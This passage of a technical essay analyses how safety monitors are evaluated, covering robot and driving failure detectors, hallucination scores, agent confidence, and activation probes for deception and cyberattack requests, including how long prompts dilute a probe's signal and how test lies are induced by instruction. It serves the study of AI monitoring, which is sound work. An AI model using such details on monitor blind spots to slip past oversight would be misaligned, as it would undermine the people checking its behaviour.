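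The extra confidence brings more false alarms. With 100 unsafe cases, moving from the average guarantee to the 95% guarantee raises B's FPR from about 45% to 50% and A's from about 75% to 90%.

A high-confidence guarantee for $\beta = 5\%$ needs 59 cases by exact calculation, about twice the 30 that Luo and colleagues recommend for the average guarantee. They put the advantage of their method much higher, arguing that a high-confidence guarantee needs a number of cases proportional to $1/\beta^2$, or about 600 here. That figure comes from a general-purpose bound that is very loose when misses are rare.

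In one of Tong's real examples, a project that forecasts state-led mass killings had 6,365 observations, only 60 of them positive. Half of the 60 were used to train the score, leaving 30 to set the threshold. With 30 cases, the strictest possible limit on the miss rate at 90% confidence is about 7%. Tong and colleagues suggest a limit of 20%, because a stricter one would push the FPR above 40%.

Newer work extends both approaches. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the Neyman–Pearson rule to multidimensional arrays in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) offer both kinds of threshold for language-model monitors in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. They recommend the high-confidence threshold when even one failure would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. In safety work, one failure is usually serious, but there are often too few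 calibration cases.

Many robot monitors avoid the shortage of unsafe cases by setting the threshold from successful runs alone. Any guarantee then covers only false alarms. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves an upper bound on its failure detector's FPR, but the bound holds only on average over calibration sets, and the evidence that the detector catches failures is experimental.

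Simulation can also supply the missing cases. In *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025) simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way. A flight was unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. They varied the aircraft's properties at random until they had 50 unsafe flights, set a conformal threshold from those, and tested the alarm on 500 flights. The miss rate, averaged over ten repetitions, stayed within every limit they tried. With 50 unsafe flights and a 5% limit, such a threshold still has about a 28% chance of a true miss rate above 5%, although simulating more unsafe flights would take only computing time. An alarm also counted as a catch if it came a quarter of a second before the acceleration reached 0.5 g, which is less time than most pilots need to react. The guarantee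 covers simulated flights, so it carries over to a real aircraft only if the simulator produces the same kinds of danger.

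## Whether the curve holds in deployment

A ROC curve measured in a test carries over to deployment only if the safe states keep the same distribution of uncertainty scores as in the test, and the unsafe states do too. The curve is often praised for not depending on the base rate of unsafe states, which is true only under the same condition.

If the distributions of uncertainty scores in safe states and in unsafe states both stayed the same, the ROC curve for a car's uncertainty estimator would not change when the car moved to a town where crashes are ten times as common.

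In practice, the base rate rarely changes alone. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car entering a roundabout, using steering networks trained only in clear weather. For the dropout version, including rain raised the estimated chance of leaving the safety boundaries from 13% to 42%. Rain also changes the camera images in safe runs, so we can't assume that their uncertainty scores stay the same.

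Safe cases are usually a mixture of easy and hard ones. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of safe windows in dry weather and 30% in rain. If 10% of the safe windows in the test are rainy, the FPR is 3.9%. In a month when half of the safe windows are rainy, the same estimator and threshold give an FPR of 15.5%.

The TPR depends on the mixture of dangers in the same way. If the alarm catches 80% of skids but only 10% of the cases where the network fails to detect a white lorry, its TPR is 73% with nine skids for every lorry and 45% with equal numbers. An engineer who has measured each group separately can recompute both rates for a new mixture, but not if it includes a kind of danger that never occurred in the test, because the alarm's detection rate for that danger is unknown.

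A threshold can also stop working while the curve stays the same, for example if a new camera doubles every score. Resetting the threshold using safe cases from the new camera solves this. If the new safe cases score as high as the unsafe ones, no threshold will restore the old performance.

A rise in the FPR is much easier to notice than a fall in the TPR. When 0.1% of windows are unsafe, the share of all windows that raise an alarm is close to the FPR, so an engineer can estimate the FPR from the first few days of logs. A fall in the TPR shows up only as failures happen.

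### Thresholds that matched until the scenes changed

Römer and colleagues, in their June 2026 study of large robot-control models, set the thresholds of five alarms by the same rule and then tested the alarms on altered scenes. The models use flow matching, which turns random noise into a planned movement in ten small steps. At each step the network outputs a velocity, which determines how the unfinished plan shifts.

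Their score, velocity-field disagreement, needs a second copy of the network, trained separately. The first network generates a plan as usual, and the second computes its own velocity at the same half-finished stages. With $s$ running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished plan), the score is

$$u=\sum_{k}\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\,\Delta s_k\,\bigl\lVert v^{(1)}_{s_k}(x_{s_k})-v^{(2)}_{s_k}(x_{s_k})\bigr\rVert^2 ,$$

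averaged over several plans, where $\Delta s_k$ is the spacing between the stages compared. The weight $s/(1-s)$ comes from a proof that, under certain conditions, the continuous version of this sum equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' distributions of plans. It is 0.25 at $s=0.2$ and 4 at $s=0.8$, so disagreement about a nearly finished plan counts far more. The second network makes each planning step take about 1.5 times as long.

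For each task, the researchers took the highest score from each of 20 successful runs in unaltered scenes, or 10 on the physical robot, and set the threshold at the 90% quantile of those scores. Every method therefore had a nominal FPR of about 10% per run, although there were too few runs to set this rate precisely.

Two of the rival alarms detect unfamiliar inputs. One, logpZO, learns the distribution of the control model's internal image features in the training data and measures how far a new image lies from it. The other, FIPER's unfamiliarity score RND-OE, trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on the training data, and the imitation gets worse on unfamiliar images.

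The tests covered an unchanged simulated T-pushing task, ten simulated household tasks with six kinds of change, and three physical robot tasks with new background objects, such as fruit or a pan. Each pair of figures below gives the TPR, then the FPR.

| Test | Runs that succeeded | Velocity disagreement | logpZO | RND-OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-pushing, no change | 20% | 38%, 11% | 19%, 13% | 15%, 14% |
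| Object layout | 64% | 86%, 23% | 98%, 50% | 98%, 57% |
| Lighting | 60% | 94%, 34% | 100%, 73% | 100%, 71% |
| Background | 55% | 94%, 40% | 99%, 67% | 100%, 67% |
| Robot's starting position | 39% | 91%, 35% | 99%, 51% | 99%, 54% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 94%, 34% | 100%, 69% | 100%, 67% |
| Camera position | 34% | 90%, 46% | 99%, 68% | 100%, 78% |
| Physical robot, new objects | 56% | 60%, 13% | 90%, 51% | 98%, 60% |

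(The TPR of 19% for logpZO follows from its balanced accuracy and FPR.)

Without any change, all three FPRs were close to the intended 10%. In the altered simulations, they averaged 34% for the new score and 63% and 65% for the two detectors of unfamiliar inputs. Römer and colleagues emphasise that the new score left 81% of successful runs unflagged, compared with 58% and 54% for the other two. Those averages include the unchanged T-pushing task, so they understate how much the rates diverged. In the altered simulations alone, the figures were 66%, 37% and 35%.

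The cause is clearest in the runs with changed lighting, where the robot still succeeded 60% of the time but the two unfamiliarity detectors flagged more than 70% of those successes. New lighting changes how an image looks but not necessarily what the robot should do, and velocity disagreement stays low when both networks still predict the right action. Its FPR was nevertheless 23% to 46% in the altered simulations, two to five times the nominal rate.

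On the unchanged task, velocity disagreement had a higher TPR and a lower FPR than both unfamiliarity detectors, so it was clearly better there. In the altered scenes, the unfamiliarity detectors caught more failures but also raised more false alarms, and the study doesn't compare the methods at equal FPRs. By a rough calculation, velocity disagreement still looks better. Cancelling logpZO's alarms at random until its FPR fell from 63% to 34% would cut its TPR to about 53%. Raising its threshold instead would probably give a higher TPR, but it would have to be far higher to match velocity disagreement's average of 92%.

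The other two alarms use the robot's planned movements. STAC measures how much the plans change from one moment to the next, and ACE is the entropy score from FIPER. In the altered simulations, both had FPRs of about 25%, with TPRs of 65% for STAC and 75% for ACE. On the physical robot, STAC caught only 4% of the failures and ACE only 22%.

### Tasks new to the monitor

A monitor that learns from failures can also come to depend on the tasks in its training data. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, trained monitors on some tasks and tested them both on new runs of those tasks and on tasks they had held out. SAFE is a small network that reads the control model's internal features and learns from successful and failed runs. These are AUCs averaged over simulated tests with several control models:

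| Monitor | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |
| logpZO, adapted to learn from failures | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.713 | 0.708 |
| Highest entropy of any movement token | 0.498 | 0.580 |

On the seen tasks, the first three monitors have AUCs within 0.02 of each other. On the unseen tasks, SAFE leads the Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.1, a gap that testing only on seen tasks would not have shown. The Mahalanobis score here compares how far the features lie from those of successful runs and from those of failed runs, allowing for how they normally vary. In one simulator, its AUC fell from 0.88 on seen tasks to 0.53 on unseen tasks.

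The spread of sampled movements performed about equally well on seen and unseen tasks, because this estimator isn't trained on the seen ones. Token entropy was close to chance on both, although that average covers only the two control models that choose movements as tokens.

SAFE's thresholds come from successful runs of the seen tasks, so the conformal guarantee on the FPR doesn't extend to the unseen tasks, where an operator would most want it.

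Lyu, Chen and Beksi (2026), in *SentryVLA*, found much larger differences between groups of tasks than between seen and unseen tasks. They measure the Mahalanobis distance of the control model's internal state $z$ from its states in normal operation, which have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)} .$$

The control model $\pi_0$ ran 500 times on each of four groups of simulated tasks. In the table, the first AUC in each pair is for seen tasks and the second is for unseen tasks. The method in the last column needs no training on the tasks, so it has only one AUC.

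| Task group | SentryVLA's distance | SAFE-MLP | Spread of sampled movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different objects | 0.982, 0.965 | 0.930, 0.929 | 0.703 |
| Different positions | 0.555, 0.581 | 0.551, 0.509 | 0.511 |
| Different goals | 0.687, 0.599 | 0.513, 0.630 | 0.621 |
| Long tasks | 0.641, 0.709 | 0.741, 0.683 | 0.519 |

SentryVLA was nearly perfect when tested with different objects. With different positions, it and every other monitor in the comparison were little better than guessing, a weakness that testing only with different objects would have missed. The "unseen" tasks were new to the monitor, but the control model had trained on them, so the test provides little evidence of how the monitor would perform on a task new to both.

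The two studies disagree about how well the spread of sampled movements works as a monitor. For the same control model on the long tasks, Gu's team report an AUC of about 0.76 and Lyu's team report 0.52. The difference may come partly from how they calculated the AUC. Lyu's team cut runs to comparable lengths in their main comparison and computed the AUC within each task, so a monitor could not raise its AUC by giving hard tasks higher scores than easy ones.

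### Confident failures

Some failures happen while the uncertainty score stays as low as in ordinary safe operation. Suppose a share $q$ of unsafe cases have the same distribution of scores as safe ones. An alarm can then catch those cases only at the rate at which it flags safe cases, so even if it catches all the others,

$$\text{TPR}\le 1-q+q\,\text{FPR}.$$

To keep the miss rate at or below $\beta$, the FPR must therefore be at least $1-\beta/q$. With a 5% limit on the miss rate, the FPR must be at least 50% if a tenth of failures are confident, and 87.5% if four tenths are. Moving the threshold can't help, because the score doesn't distinguish confident failures from safe cases. If confident failures score lower than typical safe cases, the FPR must be even higher.

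Published miss rates indicate roughly how common these failures are. On the physical robot, velocity disagreement missed 40% of failures at an FPR of 13%. When the task was to put a Lego brick in a drawer and close the drawer, the alarm missed 70% at an FPR of 10%. Römer and colleagues suggest that some situations look simple but are hard for the robot, for example because of complicated contact between objects.

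SentryVLA missed a similar share of failures in 600 simulated runs with different objects. Its distance stayed below the threshold in 103 of the 259 failed runs (40%), and it flagged only 3 of the 341 successful ones.

Not all of those 103 missed runs were confident failures, though. The AUC in the same set of runs was 0.922. If a share $q$ of failures had looked exactly like successes, the AUC could have been at most $1-q/2$, so at most about 16% of the failures can have looked that way. Lyu and colleagues chose a strict threshold by maximising $\text{TPR}-2\,\text{FPR}$. Most of the missed runs probably had somewhat raised scores, and a lower threshold would have caught them but also raised more false alarms.

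The missed failures were also the less serious ones. In 65 of the 600 runs, the robot reached a state the researchers counted as unsafe, and the alarm flagged all 65. With only 65 cases, the true miss rate for such states could still be as high as 4.5%, but that is far below 40%.

### Adding a second signal

Another signal can catch confident failures if it responds to something different. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes robots that stall or drift away from the task, which STAC can't detect when their planned movements stay consistent from one moment to the next. Christopher Agia and his co-authors therefore added a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot is making progress. Running both monitors in parallel caught more than 97% of failures. That figure should be reported with the FPR, because when either monitor can stop the robot, adding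 the second can't reduce false alarms and may increase them.

Suppose two alarms each have an FPR of 5%, and one misses 40% of failures while the other misses 30%. If their errors are independent, sounding an alarm when either goes off lowers the miss rate to 12% and raises the FPR to 9.75%. Whether the pair is worth having depends on how it compares with each single alarm at an FPR of 9.75%. Independence is an optimistic assumption when both alarms use scores from the same control model, because both may miss an unsafe state that the model represents as ordinary.

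Lyu and colleagues instead added two scores together in SentryVLA. One is the distance, and the other predicts how far a proposed movement lies from what a human demonstrator would have done. They standardised both and weighted them 0.65 and 0.35. The AUC was 0.922 for the distance alone, 0.884 for the movement score alone and 0.937 for the sum. The gain is small, and the weights were the best of those they tried on the validation and test runs. In the four groups of tasks, adding the movement score raised the AUC by at most 0.03 and did not reduce the monitor's weakness with different positions.

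### What happens after the alarm

Most ROC curves describe an alarm that has no effect on the car. Once a car brakes or hands over to its driver, its state changes, and so does every later image and score. Michelmore and colleagues point out in the 2019 paper that a controller's inputs depend on all its earlier decisions, so scores recorded while another controller was driving may come from situations that the new one rarely meets. In a closed-loop test, the alarm triggers these responses and the outcome is measured.

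They ran such a test in the CARLA simulator with a car 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. The steering network had a probability distribution for each weight in its last layers, so each draw of weights gave a new prediction for the same image. The main measure, decision confidence, was the share of these predictions that fell close to the steering angle the car was about to use.

| Condition | Response |
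|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.7, but mutual information above 0.45 | Slow down |
| Confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 | Slow down and alert the driver |
| Confidence below 0.6 | Brake and ask the driver to take over |

In unfamiliar conditions without the warnings, the estimated probability of a safe run was 0.00. With them it was 0.90, with a margin of 0.05. The margin comes from a formula that gives the number of simulated runs needed for an error of at most $\theta$ with confidence $1-\gamma$:

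$$n>\frac{1}{2\theta^2}\ln\frac{2}{\gamma}.$$

For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 738 runs.

Raising the probability of a safe run from 0.00 to 0.90 would mean little by itself, because a car that brakes at the first image would also avoid every collision. The researchers therefore also tested the warnings in the situation the network had trained on. The probability of a safe run there was 1.00, with the same margin, and the car never asked the driver to take over. They call this full autonomy, but the car may still have slowed down needlessly.

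The result shows that uncertainty warnings can prevent crashes as well as predict them. It is weaker evidence about other obstacles and roads, because the researchers chose thresholds to catch a rise in uncertainty they had already seen as the car approached this obstacle. They also treated the problem as solved once the car had stopped and asked for help, which assumes a driver is ready to take over. In the AutoAgent0 test, where a car had to complete its route, a similar monitor lowered the success rate.

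Lyu and colleagues ran a smaller closed-loop test of SentryVLA on a physical robot arm. They placed an object beyond the arm's reach, so that trying to grasp it would push the joints to their limits. Without the monitor, the arm's built-in protection shut it down in all 20 trials. When the monitor paused the arm at high distance scores, it prevented the shutdown in 16 of 20 trials (80%, exact 95% interval 56% to 94%). Stopping was right in every trial, so the test doesn't measure how often the monitor would interrupt useful work.

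### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

A method for reporting closed-loop results comes from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They give each test case a safety value $S$ and a mission value $M$, which describe how safe the system remains afterwards and how much of its job it gets done. They then average three differences over all cases:

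- Safety gain is $S$ with the monitor minus $S$ without it.
- Residual hazard is $S$ with a perfect model minus $S$ with the monitored one.
- Availability cost is $M$ without the monitor minus $M$ with it.

The first two measures add up to the hazard of the system without a monitor. In the simplest setting, all unsafe cases do the same harm, detection always prevents that harm, and all false alarms are equally bad. The three measures then equal $\pi\,\text{TPR}$, $\pi(1-\text{TPR})$ and $(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$, so they add no information beyond the operating point and the base rate $\pi$. They become informative when a simulation supplies the real consequences.

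Guerin and colleagues tried both versions on a simulated car with a pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and the car braked if the detector found someone in its path. The monitor also stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or detections appeared too suddenly. They did 53 runs, with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare added to the images.

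| What they counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors caught | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The first row corresponds to a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 9%, which looks decent for an alarm. But in the second row, the monitor prevented only half of the accidents and cut the car's driving time by 80%. As in the earlier calculations for frames and runs, an FPR of 9% per image would stop nearly every run of 220 images.

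Both figures in the second row need some caution. Accidents happened in 15% of the runs, so the monitor prevented about four out of eight accidents. The simulation also ended each run at the first emergency stop and counted the remaining time as lost, but a real car could drive on after a false alarm.

In another test, false alarms were themselves dangerous. A drone that has lost its position looks for a place to land, and a monitor checks each candidate area in a sharper image. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, perhaps over a road. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged by how well it spotted unsafe areas, but only about a third when judged by where the drone would have come down, because it sometimes rejected the only good place to land.

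*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same measures to a vision-based aircraft landing system that made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors together rejected about half of the errors, with an availability cost of about 0.3. If this figure is a share of all images, the monitors also rejected nearly 38% of the images that the system handled correctly. A TPR of 50% at an FPR of 38% is only slightly better than rejecting images at random.

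## The same curves for language models and AI agents

A ROC curve requires only scored cases labelled safe or unsafe, so a case can also be a chatbot's answer, a conversation, or the work of an AI agent, meaning a language model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. These cases are harder to label than a car leaving the road, because it takes judgement to decide whether a reply is a lie or a request is dangerous. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model.

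| Case | Positive class | Usual source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Wrong answer | A language model that compares it with a reference answer |
| Agent's run | Failed task | A program that checks the result, for example in a booking database |
| Reply | Lie | A rule about the instructions the model received |
| Conversation | High stakes | A language model, with spot checks by people |
| Request | Help with a cyberattack | Security experts |

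Few of these positives are strictly unsafe, since many wrong answers harm nobody. Labels for individual agent steps are also scarce. τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tests, has no step-level labels, so *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) compares its uncertainty scores with whether the whole run failed.

### Scores for a single answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The cheapest scores come straight from these probabilities. Token entropy applies the usual entropy formula to the next token, and the analyst then takes the average or the maximum over the answer. Perplexity uses only the probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_L$ of the tokens that the model actually wrote:

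$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\ln p_j\right).$$

Both scores mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model that always names the right city may still split its probability between "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Comparing several sampled answers word by word has the same problem.

Semantic entropy was designed to remove it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

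1. Sample several answers to the same question, ten in their experiments, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. A second language model, GPT-3.5, made this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. If the probabilities aren't available, use each group's share of the answers instead.
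4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_{k}P(C_k)\ln P(C_k).$$

Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The semantic entropy computed from these shares is 0.90 nats. If all ten answers name Canberra in different wordings, the semantic entropy is zero, although the entropy over exact wordings is $\ln 10$, or 2.30 nats. The semantic entropy is also zero if all ten answers name Sydney.

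Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy flagged wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences and 0.698 for a method that shows the model its own sampled answers and asks whether the main one is true.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Sebastian Farquhar warned that the most dangerous failures are the confident and systematic ones, which the method doesn't catch. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds token probabilities to the comparison of meanings, which can help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, but errors that are both consistent and confident remain hard to detect.

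### Newer comparisons on wrong answers

Semantic entropy did much worse in a larger comparison from June 2026. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets with the same prompts and the same generated answers for every detector. These are the average AUCs for question answering with four fairly small open models:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
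|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Probability the model gives to "False" when asked about its answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA, a classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the 2024 study, semantic entropy beat a trained classifier of the same general type, which had an AUC of 0.687. Several differences could explain the reversal. *OpenHalDet* used five sampled answers instead of ten, and its average includes multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies and grouping answers by meaning helps little. It also includes questions that come with a passage containing the answer, whereas Farquhar's team removed such passages because the models made too few mistakes with them.

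SAPLMA also had an advantage because it was trained on 60% of each dataset and then tested on questions from the same dataset. Farquhar and colleagues found that their trained classifier performed worse when its training questions came from other datasets. A company that can label a few hundred of its own users' questions should probably train a classifier, but the evidence for using one on questions unlike those the company has labelled is much weaker.

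### Agents that fail

An agent takes many actions in a run, and their scores can be combined in different ways. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, show how much this choice matters. They ran five models on 478 tasks, mostly simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies, and recorded three extra runs per task to measure agreement.

| Type of score | Extra work per task | AUC |
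|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | None | 0.63 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One model call | 0.69 |
| Agreement between the closing messages of repeated runs | Three runs | 0.60 |
| Agreement between the actions in repeated runs | Three runs | 0.71 |
| Agreement between outcomes, judged by another model | Three runs, three model calls | 0.69 |

These averages are too optimistic, because they use the best score of each type for every combination of model and dataset, while an engineer would have to pick one in advance. With token probabilities, that choice is close to guesswork. For Qwen3.5-9B on the phone-company tasks, the probability of the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.73 when averaged over all turns and 0.23 for the first turn alone. Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5. Some of this is noise, since the 95% intervals typically extended about 0.10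 on either side, but 21 of those intervals lay entirely below 0.5.

Agreement between outcomes can also mislead. GPT-4o-mini completed only 11% of the phone-company tasks, and judged agreement had an AUC of 0.34 on them. In most of the pairs the judge compared, both runs had failed, and an agent that fails the same way every time looks reliable by this measure. Repeating a run is also impractical outside a simulator when the task has real effects, such as cancelling a flight.

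All these scores describe finished runs. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to state their confidence at every step of long web research tasks, to see whether a warning could come earlier. They used five open models, three sets of questions and eight runs per question. A language model compared each final answer with the reference answer.

At the last step, stated confidence had a mean AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, no score exceeded 0.60, and even at 90% of the way none reached 0.70. The published precision and TPR, together with an average failure rate of 62%, give approximate FPRs:

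| When | Alarm if confidence is below | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 80% | 62% | 48% |
| Halfway | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| At the end | 80% | 46% | 4% |
| At the end | 90% | 76% | 17% |

The halfway alarms are barely better than chance. The proposed explanation is that agents often drop one line of search and start another, so their early confidence is about a path they later abandon. On the hardest-to-find web questions, 87% of runs included at least one switch. Coding agents switched less, perhaps because their commands change files and commit the agent to a path. Their halfway AUCs were 0.66 to 0.78.

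For research tasks, Li, Yu and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting if its confidence is low, which gave more correct answers for the same number of steps than interrupting the run. Waiting is sensible when the agent only reads web pages, but if it deletes files or sends money, the alarm has to come before the action. Their evidence gives little reason to trust stated confidence that early. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that in runs of up to 50 steps, stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

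### Classifiers that read internal activity

SAPLMA belongs to a family of monitors called activation probes. As a language model processes text, each token produces a long list of numbers, or activations, inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest takes the activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of the $n$ tokens from one layer, applies the same learned weights $w$ to each, and averages:

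$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}w^\top x_j .$$

A probe's score measures how closely a model's internal activity resembles its activity in labelled examples of, for instance, deception. Because the score doesn't measure uncertainty, a probe could in principle flag a lie told with complete confidence. But it needs labelled examples and may miss dangers they don't cover. Like ReAP's learned risk score, a probe's score can still be compared with entropy or stated confidence on the same ROC plot.

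Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built one of the best-known deception probes in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025). Their stated threshold allows false alarms on 1% of ordinary replies. A replication in *Did you lie?* (2026) matched the published performance only by copying a discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of all token scores pooled across the calibration replies, instead of averaging the scores within each reply and taking the 99th percentile of those averages.

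The two thresholds can be far apart. If token scores were independent with a standard deviation of 1, the 99th percentile would be 2.33 above the mean for single tokens but only 0.23 above it for averages over 100 tokens. The per-token threshold would flag practically no safe replies, but it would also miss many lies that the lower threshold catches. Real token scores aren't independent, and short replies with high scores could raise the FPR, so the true FPR per reply could be above or below 1%. The same problem arises when a robot's false alarms are reported per frame but its operator cares about whole runs.

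*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Probes for Llama 3.3 70B were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets. The mean AUC was above 0.91, but at an FPR of 1% the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

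McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither could work alone where false alarms directly affect users. But the probe takes about a millionth as much compute as the larger monitors, because it uses activations the model has already computed. They therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter, with an FPR of perhaps 20% to 40%, that passes suspicious conversations to a larger monitor.

### How Google weighted the errors

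Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they chose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates instead of fixing the FPR. The weights were 50 for the FPR on ordinary requests, 5 for miss rates, and 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions, which resemble attacks. The data used to set the threshold contained none of these security questions.

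With these weights, one percentage point of FPR counts as much as ten points of miss rate. The weights apply to rates, not single cases, so they don't mean that Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a missed attack. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a point of FPR means nearly 10,000 times as many errors as a point of miss rate, so the weights imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

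An earlier version gave misses a weight of only 1. The results for the probe design that the researchers selected show what the change did:

| Test requests | Error | Miss weight 5 | Miss weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Very long ordinary requests | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 16.7% |
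| Very long attack requests | Misses | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacks that emerge over several turns | Misses | 26% | 39% |

On short requests, the looser setting raises the FPR by about half a point and lowers the miss rate by eight points, or roughly 17 points for each point of FPR. That is a good trade if a point of FPR matters as much as ten points of miss rate, but not if it matters as much as fifty. Kramár and colleagues also tried hard limits on the FPR but found the resulting jumps in the metric confusing. Weights give a smoother target for choosing between designs, but a fixed FPR is easier for outsiders to interpret and would make these results easier to compare with those of McKenzie and colleagues.

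For very long requests, a probe's design matters as much as its threshold. The simple averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of those in very long prompts, where a few suspicious tokens barely affect an average over hundreds of thousands. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so prompt length hardly dilutes the signal.

### One percent of a million conversations

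A popular chatbot might have a million safe conversations a day. At an FPR of 1%, its monitor would raise 10,000 false alarms. Checking them at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If there were also 100 dangerous conversations and the monitor caught 43% of them, reviewers would find one real case for about every 230 false alarms. This is why language model researchers often report the TPR at an FPR of 1%, and why the TPR at 0.1% or 0.01% would often be more useful.

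At an FPR of 1%, a robot cell that completes 1,000 tasks a day would stop needlessly ten times. If an operator can restart it in a minute, the cell loses ten minutes a day. Even an FPR of 10% might be acceptable if a missed failure would wreck an expensive part. A robot alarm with an FPR of 10% therefore isn't necessarily a worse design than a chatbot monitor with an FPR of 0.1%.

A second monitor can reduce the load, but by less than you would expect from its overall FPR. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a monitor, wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests and 14% of harmless security questions. The first monitor's false alarms will mostly be confusing cases like the security questions. If the second monitor wrongly flagged 14% of all 10,000, 1,400 would remain, compared with 30 at 0.3%.

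Very low FPRs are also hard to measure. Setting a threshold for an FPR of 0.01% takes at least 9,999 safe cases. The smallest test set used by McKenzie and colleagues had 86 conversations, and only the 43 low-stakes ones count as safe cases. With 43 safe cases, an FPR of 1% allows no false alarms, so one odd conversation can determine the threshold for that dataset.

### Labels given by other models

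Label errors distort the results most at these low rates. Suppose a perfect monitor scores every dangerous conversation higher than any safe one, but the model that labels the test set has labeled some dangerous conversations safe. If these make up a share $m$ of the cases labeled safe and score like the other dangerous ones, the measured TPR at an FPR of $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/m$ when $\alpha$ is below $m$. With $m$ at 2%, the perfect monitor appears to catch only 50% of dangerous conversations at an FPR of 1%, even though its measured AUC is still 0.99.

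A low TPR at 1% FPR can result from bad labels as well as a bad monitor. The simplest check is to have people read the few highest-scoring cases that were labeled safe.

Using a model to label test data can also make the test too easy. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the stakes of each conversation, then dropped the ambiguous and low-confidence cases. People checked samples of the labels and mostly agreed with them. But real users have ambiguous conversations, and a monitor probably makes most of its mistakes on those. *OpenHalDet* used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers and excluded refusals to answer.

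When the same model labels a monitor's training and test data, any mistakes the monitor shares with that model count as correct. McKenzie and colleagues, who used GPT-4o for labelling, acknowledge that their probes may have learned what GPT-4o labels as high stakes rather than a broader concept.

### Test prompts that give themselves away

Natural examples of a model lying are rare, so researchers instruct models to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses replies from Liars' Bench, a collection in which the instructions tell the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise gets right. A probe could do well on these replies by detecting the instruction rather than the lie, so the study also tests its probes on other types of lie.

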